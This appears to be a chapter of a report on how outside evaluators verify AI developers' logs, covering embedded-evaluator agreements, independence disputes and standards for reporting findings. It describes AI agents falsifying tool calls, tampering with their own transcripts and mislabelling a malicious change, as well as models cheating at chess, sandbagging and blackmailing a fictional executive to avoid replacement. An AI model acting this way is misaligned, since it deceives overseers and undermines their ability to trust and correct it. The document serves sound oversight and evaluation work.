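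Access like this should help most with completeness. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had to ask for each dataset and then work out what was missing from it. An evaluator who can search the company's systems can choose the transcripts directly. But the evaluator still depends on what the company chose to log, and can't read millions of pages any more easily than anyone else.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model at different stages of training, which would allow experiments that were impossible in the Hugging Face case.

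Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Checking this means searching an enormous quantity of logs for such attempts, so the verdict will depend heavily on how reliably Apollo's searches detect them.

Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An investigator might lose useful testimony this way, but readers will know which statements the company was willing to attest to.

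### The dispute over independence

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this objection, because its scope excluded the training that produced the behaviour, which is arguably what other developers and regulators most need to understand.

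OpenAI's control over publication also limits how far readers can check the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they had to paraphrase others. They marked some paraphrases as uncertain because they hadn't fully understood the original passages, which readers can't see to judge for themselves.

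Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms of their agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a later, weaker commitment, the accord several AI companies signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

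Financial ties raise similar doubts. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a reason to avoid displeasing a business partner.

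METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation apart from free computing. But it relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

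The footnote is candid, and it suggests being careful about the report's emphasis and tone. The incentive is more likely to have softened these, on which OpenAI also gave feedback, than to have changed a count of transcripts. OpenAI's conduct also gives METR's defence some support, because it expanded the data twice after the investigators reported gaps, when it could have held them to the original two days. That is a reason to trust the findings within the agreed scope, but it doesn't show what lay outside that scope, and a company with more to hide might not invite investigators at all.

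Investigators also need employees who are willing to talk. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company assembled the datasets. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Both had worked on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI disputes their account, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may find it harder to learn which records exist and what to ask for.

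## How to report conclusions drawn from someone else's records

Few readers of the Hugging Face report will ever see the transcripts behind it. The rest rely on what the investigators wrote and what OpenAI let them publish. Most conclusions drawn from a developer's logs reach the public in a similar way, so the verifier has to tell readers enough about the records for them to decide how far to trust the conclusions.

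### Where the records and numbers came from

A report should state who recorded the runs, who chose the ones the verifier saw, and how they chose them. In the Hugging Face case, most of the transcripts came from a search for runs that mentioned the agents' message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, but agents shared the method for falsifying them on that board, so the rate among all the agents that OpenAI launched was probably much lower.

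Readers also need to know what the verifier asked for and didn't get, and why. If a report mentions only that exact times were unavailable, readers can't tell whether the developer failed to record them, lacked the time to extract them or refused to hand them over. Wijk and colleagues avoid this doubt by including OpenAI's explanation for the missing times.

Every count needs a denominator, and there may be several to choose from. About 700 agents took part in the attack:

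- Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined in.
- The 700 were about 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board during the period.
- They were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

A careful report gives both figures, "nine in ten agents joined the attack" and "a few per cent", and describes the group each one covers. The first alone would badly mislead readers about the typical agent, and the second alone would hide how readily agents joined once they were in contact with others.

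Percentages from small samples also need a margin of error. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs (30%), the agent had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the share among all runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

A verifier can find a striking sentence in almost any large set of transcripts, so they should state whether they drew a quoted excerpt at random, considered it typical or picked it for its interest. One diagram in the Hugging Face report shows three passages of reasoning side by side, with a caption saying that they come from different agents. Without that caption, a reader would probably take them for one agent's train of thought.

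If an AI judge did the counting, readers need to know what definition it applied, how many human labels were used to estimate its error rates, and whether those labels came from transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric. The definition alone can change the result a lot, as it did when the Hugging Face investigators counted the agents interested in tampering with their transcripts.

### Redactions and the right to edit

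METR puts a redaction summary at the top of its reports. According to the summary in the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and general terms of the work, and METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each important removal. If they couldn't agree, the summary would have disclosed the removal.

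The report also puts raw reasoning in quotation marks, paraphrased reasoning in curly braces, and any part whose meaning the investigators weren't sure of in angle brackets. This takes almost no effort, and it stops readers from drawing conclusions from wording that wasn't the agent's.

Readers of a redaction summary still have to trust the verifier's view of what is important. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says it noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective, and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

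Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth took part and left, or what its records would have shown. METR wants future assessments to follow clearer standards on disclosure. A simple improvement would be to publish the number of companies that started, the number of redactions, and a general reason for each redaction, such as "model architecture" or "security".

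Developers should be able to correct mistakes in a verifier's report, since an outsider will misunderstand some records. But readers should know whether the developer could change only facts, or also emphasis and tone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. The verifier could publish each correction the developer requested, along with the verifier's response.

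### Marking the support for each claim

Claims in the same paragraph can rest on very different support. For the folder of 100 programming tasks, a verifier might mark them like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The files match the hashes that the company published after each run | Checked by the verifier |
| The company ran each task only once | Developer statement |
| The agent worked out the date repair for itself | Inferred from a transcript that shows no outside help |

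A report that says records were "checked" should also say how. The Hugging Face investigators could say only that they had noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts. That is a weaker check than comparing the files with an independent copy, and readers couldn't tell which was done if the report said only "verified".

If a conclusion depends on something the developer stated, the report should include that statement as a condition. For example, "The agent solves about 60% of such tasks at the first attempt" is true only if the developer ran each task once, so the sentence should begin "If, as the developer states, it ran each task once". Otherwise readers may quote the conclusion without noticing that nobody checked the condition.

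Explanations of why something happened should almost always be reported as inferences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into the system's design and training, its context, and the agent's errors of understanding or decision. It connects these causes to the records that could test them: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent gives generic advice because a rate limit sometimes stops it from looking up orders. Someone who read only the conversation might blame the agent's judgement. A report that names a cause should therefore also identify the record that could disprove it, and state whether the verifier saw that record.

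### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though they expect much of it to apply elsewhere. Several of its requirements would suit any report based on logs:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active during the test;
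- the number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty;
- the grading method and, if a model did the grading, whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones;
- the results that would have disproved the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance;
- any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results.

These details can change the meaning of a score. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed a published laboratory benchmark from multiple choice to open questions before testing its o3 model on it. OpenAI disclosed the change. Otherwise, readers who compared o3's score with published results would have been comparing two different tests without knowing it.

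The standard applies only to reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement by honestly describing a bad test. The standard also assumes that the reader's main problem is understanding a test that the developer ran. Its summary checklist has no entries for who selected the transcripts, what an outsider requested but didn't receive, or who could edit the text. A verifier working from someone else's records would have to add them.

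### Assurance in accounting and in AI

Financial auditors use different wording for different depths of work. A full audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditors test the records, seek confirmation from outsiders such as banks, and state their opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A review gives *limited assurance*. The auditors mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures, and they report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts were materially wrong.

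Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels on a similar principle:

| Level | Typical work and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of testing, with access to reasoning traces and written statements from the company | The auditor found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Any intentional concealment |
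| 2, moderate | Months of work, with samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Years of work, with full access to models, detailed logs and relevant communications | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
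| 4, very high | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Computing alone cost about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation, so reading transcripts on that scale would use most of such a budget.

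The levels help readers avoid treating a three-week test as proof that nothing is wrong. But a real investigation may not fit any of them. The Hugging Face investigators had far more raw reasoning than a sample of logs would normally provide, yet they couldn't query the main model, which even level 1 access allows. A report that gives a level should therefore also describe the access the investigators had.

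The comparison with accounting also has several limits. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while evaluators still disagree about what counts as cheating. Accountants can also usually judge whether an error is material by the amount of money involved, but if a developer ran a million harmless agents and one that disabled its own monitoring, that one would matter more than any average.

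AI auditors also have fewer outside records to check against than financial auditors do. A bank keeps its own record of a company's payments, but often only the developer has a record of what its agents did. Financial accounts also cover a year that has ended, while Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when any of those assumptions stops being true.

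I think the most awkward difference is that managers may not know their records are false. A limited review depends heavily on managers' answers, and the proposed levels mainly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company. But an honest company can pass on false records if its agents have altered them, as happened in the Hugging Face case. A report should therefore give separate reasons for trusting the company and for trusting the logs.

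### Anecdotes and the ape-language comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025, all at the UK AI Security Institute) examines research on whether AI systems engage in *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that their developers or users don't want. The paper compares this research, which relies heavily on transcripts, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language.

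In the best-known anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Her admirers took this as an invented phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such pairs of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funding collapsed after he published his results.

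Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming:

- *Striking stories lose their context.* People often repeat that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. They seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.
- *Definitions include innocent behaviour.* In a study of models that cheat at chess, a "hack" could be just an unexpected move, which might simply be a bad one. (They accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)
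- *Control conditions don't exclude dull explanations.* When researchers tell a model to underperform and it does, the result is also what one would expect from a model that follows instructions.
- *The cover story does much of the work.* A model with contradictory instructions about shutting down may waver between them, which sounds sinister. Wavering between two desserts would be the same behaviour.

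They recommend giving the frequency of a behaviour and the circumstances along with any example, and testing a stated hypothesis against a suitable control.

Their own paper shows why the first of these recommendations matters. It reports in one passage that models that used a hint mentioned it in 20–30% of cases, and in another that they *failed* to mention it in about 20–30%. The earlier figure of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the first version. Mistakes like this are easy to make when people report a percentage without fully describing what it counts.

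Several researchers responded to the critique in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Ryan Greenblatt felt that it grouped his work with weaker studies, although it had praised his study's control condition. Sören Mindermann said that the criticisms applied less broadly than a quick reader might think, and that a fast-moving field needs quick exploration as well as rigour. Both are right that the critique is narrower than its reception suggested. It states that its criticisms don't apply to every paper, yet David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited it as showing that such tests are designed to grab headlines.

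Aengus Lynch, who led the study in which models blackmailed a fictional executive, defended dramatic demonstrations as a way to show people what the risk looks like. He described closing off the harmless options one by one until the harmful act was the best one left. The model could still have accepted being replaced. Showing people the risk is a reasonable purpose, but the design can't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said they had made the artificial conditions very prominent and weren't necessarily to blame if others misread the results.

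In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne finds the core recommendations hard to argue against and suspects that people disagree mainly about how widely the criticisms apply. I disagree with Summerfield and colleagues about what a single case can show. They compare it to a tennis player calling a good serve out, which could be an honest mistake unless it keeps happening. I agree that one bad call doesn't show the player is dishonest, but one reliable recording would establish that the player called the serve out.

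The critique also predates the Hugging Face attack. Because nobody staged that attack, it is now much harder to argue that serious misconduct appears only in contrived scenarios. The advice on reporting still holds, because a real incident doesn't show how often such conduct occurs or why.

### Words such as "wanted" and "knew"

Suppose a verifier writes, of the agent that repaired the date program: "It knew that the notes file was off limits and wanted to hide that it had used it." The transcript might support only this:

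> The agent was instructed not to open the notes file. It opened the file at step 12 and wrote, "This has the expected output." It submitted that output and did not mention the file in its final message.

The original sentence adds two claims. "Knew" implies that the agent had registered the instruction and that the instruction still affected its choice at step 12. A passage in which the agent discusses the instruction would support this, but only to the extent that the trace faithfully reflects the agent's reasoning. "Wanted to hide" implies a purpose, but the agent may have left out the file because the user had asked for a one-line answer. An experimenter could test this by asking the agent for a full account of its work and checking whether it still leaves out the file.

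Summerfield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to "deception", which requires an agent to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. An agent that reports a false result may simply have made an error. They also object to claiming that models "know" when someone is testing them if the only evidence is that models can sort other conversations into tests and real use. A program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones, they note, doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

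Some evidence supports stronger wording. Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal patterns for words such as "fictional", and this experiment gives some reason to say that the model had treated the blackmail scenario as a test. A sentence in the model's trace couldn't establish that on its own.

Avoiding these words altogether would make reports hard to read, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that they are sometimes reasonable. Bland wording can also mislead. An agent in the Hugging Face attack gave a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and a summary that mentioned only a proposed change would leave out the most important fact, which is that the change was malicious and its description misleading. A verifier can plainly describe the action and its misleading effect, then discuss the motive separately as an inference.

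### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the verifier's draft report on the 100 programming tasks says: "The logs prove the agent did not cheat." With invented figures, a defensible version might read:

> We found no cheating in the 60 passing runs that the company gave us. By cheating we mean looking up a solution, reading the hidden tests or writing code only to satisfy them. An AI judge searched all 60 transcripts and flagged five. Two of us read those five separately, and neither found any cheating. In an earlier check, the judge caught 34 of 40 transcripts into which we had inserted a cheat, so we may have missed one or two cheating runs. The company selected the files and says it ran each task once. We drew 20 machine starts at random from its cloud provider's list and found a transcript for each, but up to 14% of runs could still be missing. The company declined to show us the scaffold's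 code, so we don't know whether it contained solutions. We also can't tell whether the model had memorised any during training. Our finding applies only to these tasks and to the model version tested in September.

"One or two" follows from the judge's error rate. The judge missed 6 of the 40 altered transcripts, and at that rate it would miss a single cheating run 15% of the time and both of two about 2% of the time. But catching 34 of 40 is also compatible with a true catch rate of only 70%. At that rate, the judge would miss both of two cheating runs 9% of the time and all of three about 3% of the time. So at 95% confidence, there are at most two cheating runs.

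This assumes that the judge detects real cheating as easily as the cheating that the verifiers inserted, and that its misses are independent. A judge that always overlooks one method of cheating could miss every run that used it. A longer report should list the methods that the verifiers inserted.

The new version is much longer, and many readers will see only a headline, so the verifier should also write a short version before someone else does: "Outside reviewers found no cheating in 60 passing runs, but may have missed one or two."

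### What to record and what to publish

A verifier can report only on records that still exist. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep the information investigators would need and to provide it on request. Public incident databases are a poor substitute because companies contribute to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning traces.

European rules cover part of this. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls for "state-of-the-art model evaluations", according to Transformer. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the Code called for the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis. The EU had not then explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, but this requirement doesn't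 apply yet.

Publishing the transcripts would let other people check a verifier's reading. Kirgis and colleagues think developers should normally release the logs behind their benchmark results, with controls on access where necessary. They expect objections about trade secrets, privacy and contamination, and propose to address them by anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

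The objections justify withholding different things. Privacy justifies removing customers' names and data, but rarely justifies hiding how many transcripts the verifier read. Contamination justifies keeping test questions and solutions off the web while a benchmark is in use, since agents have found benchmark answers online. Transcripts containing them could be published once the benchmark is retired. Trade secret objections are harder for an outsider to judge, because even a count can reveal something. OpenAI had some figures on the length of its transcripts removed from the Hugging Face report for this reason.

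Some details could also help people cause harm, especially in tests related to weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

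A verifier who can't publish the transcripts could still publish a hash of the complete set. If a court or regulator later obtained the files, it could confirm that they were the same ones the verifier had read. A hash for each transcript would also let the developer disclose a single disputed run without releasing the rest.
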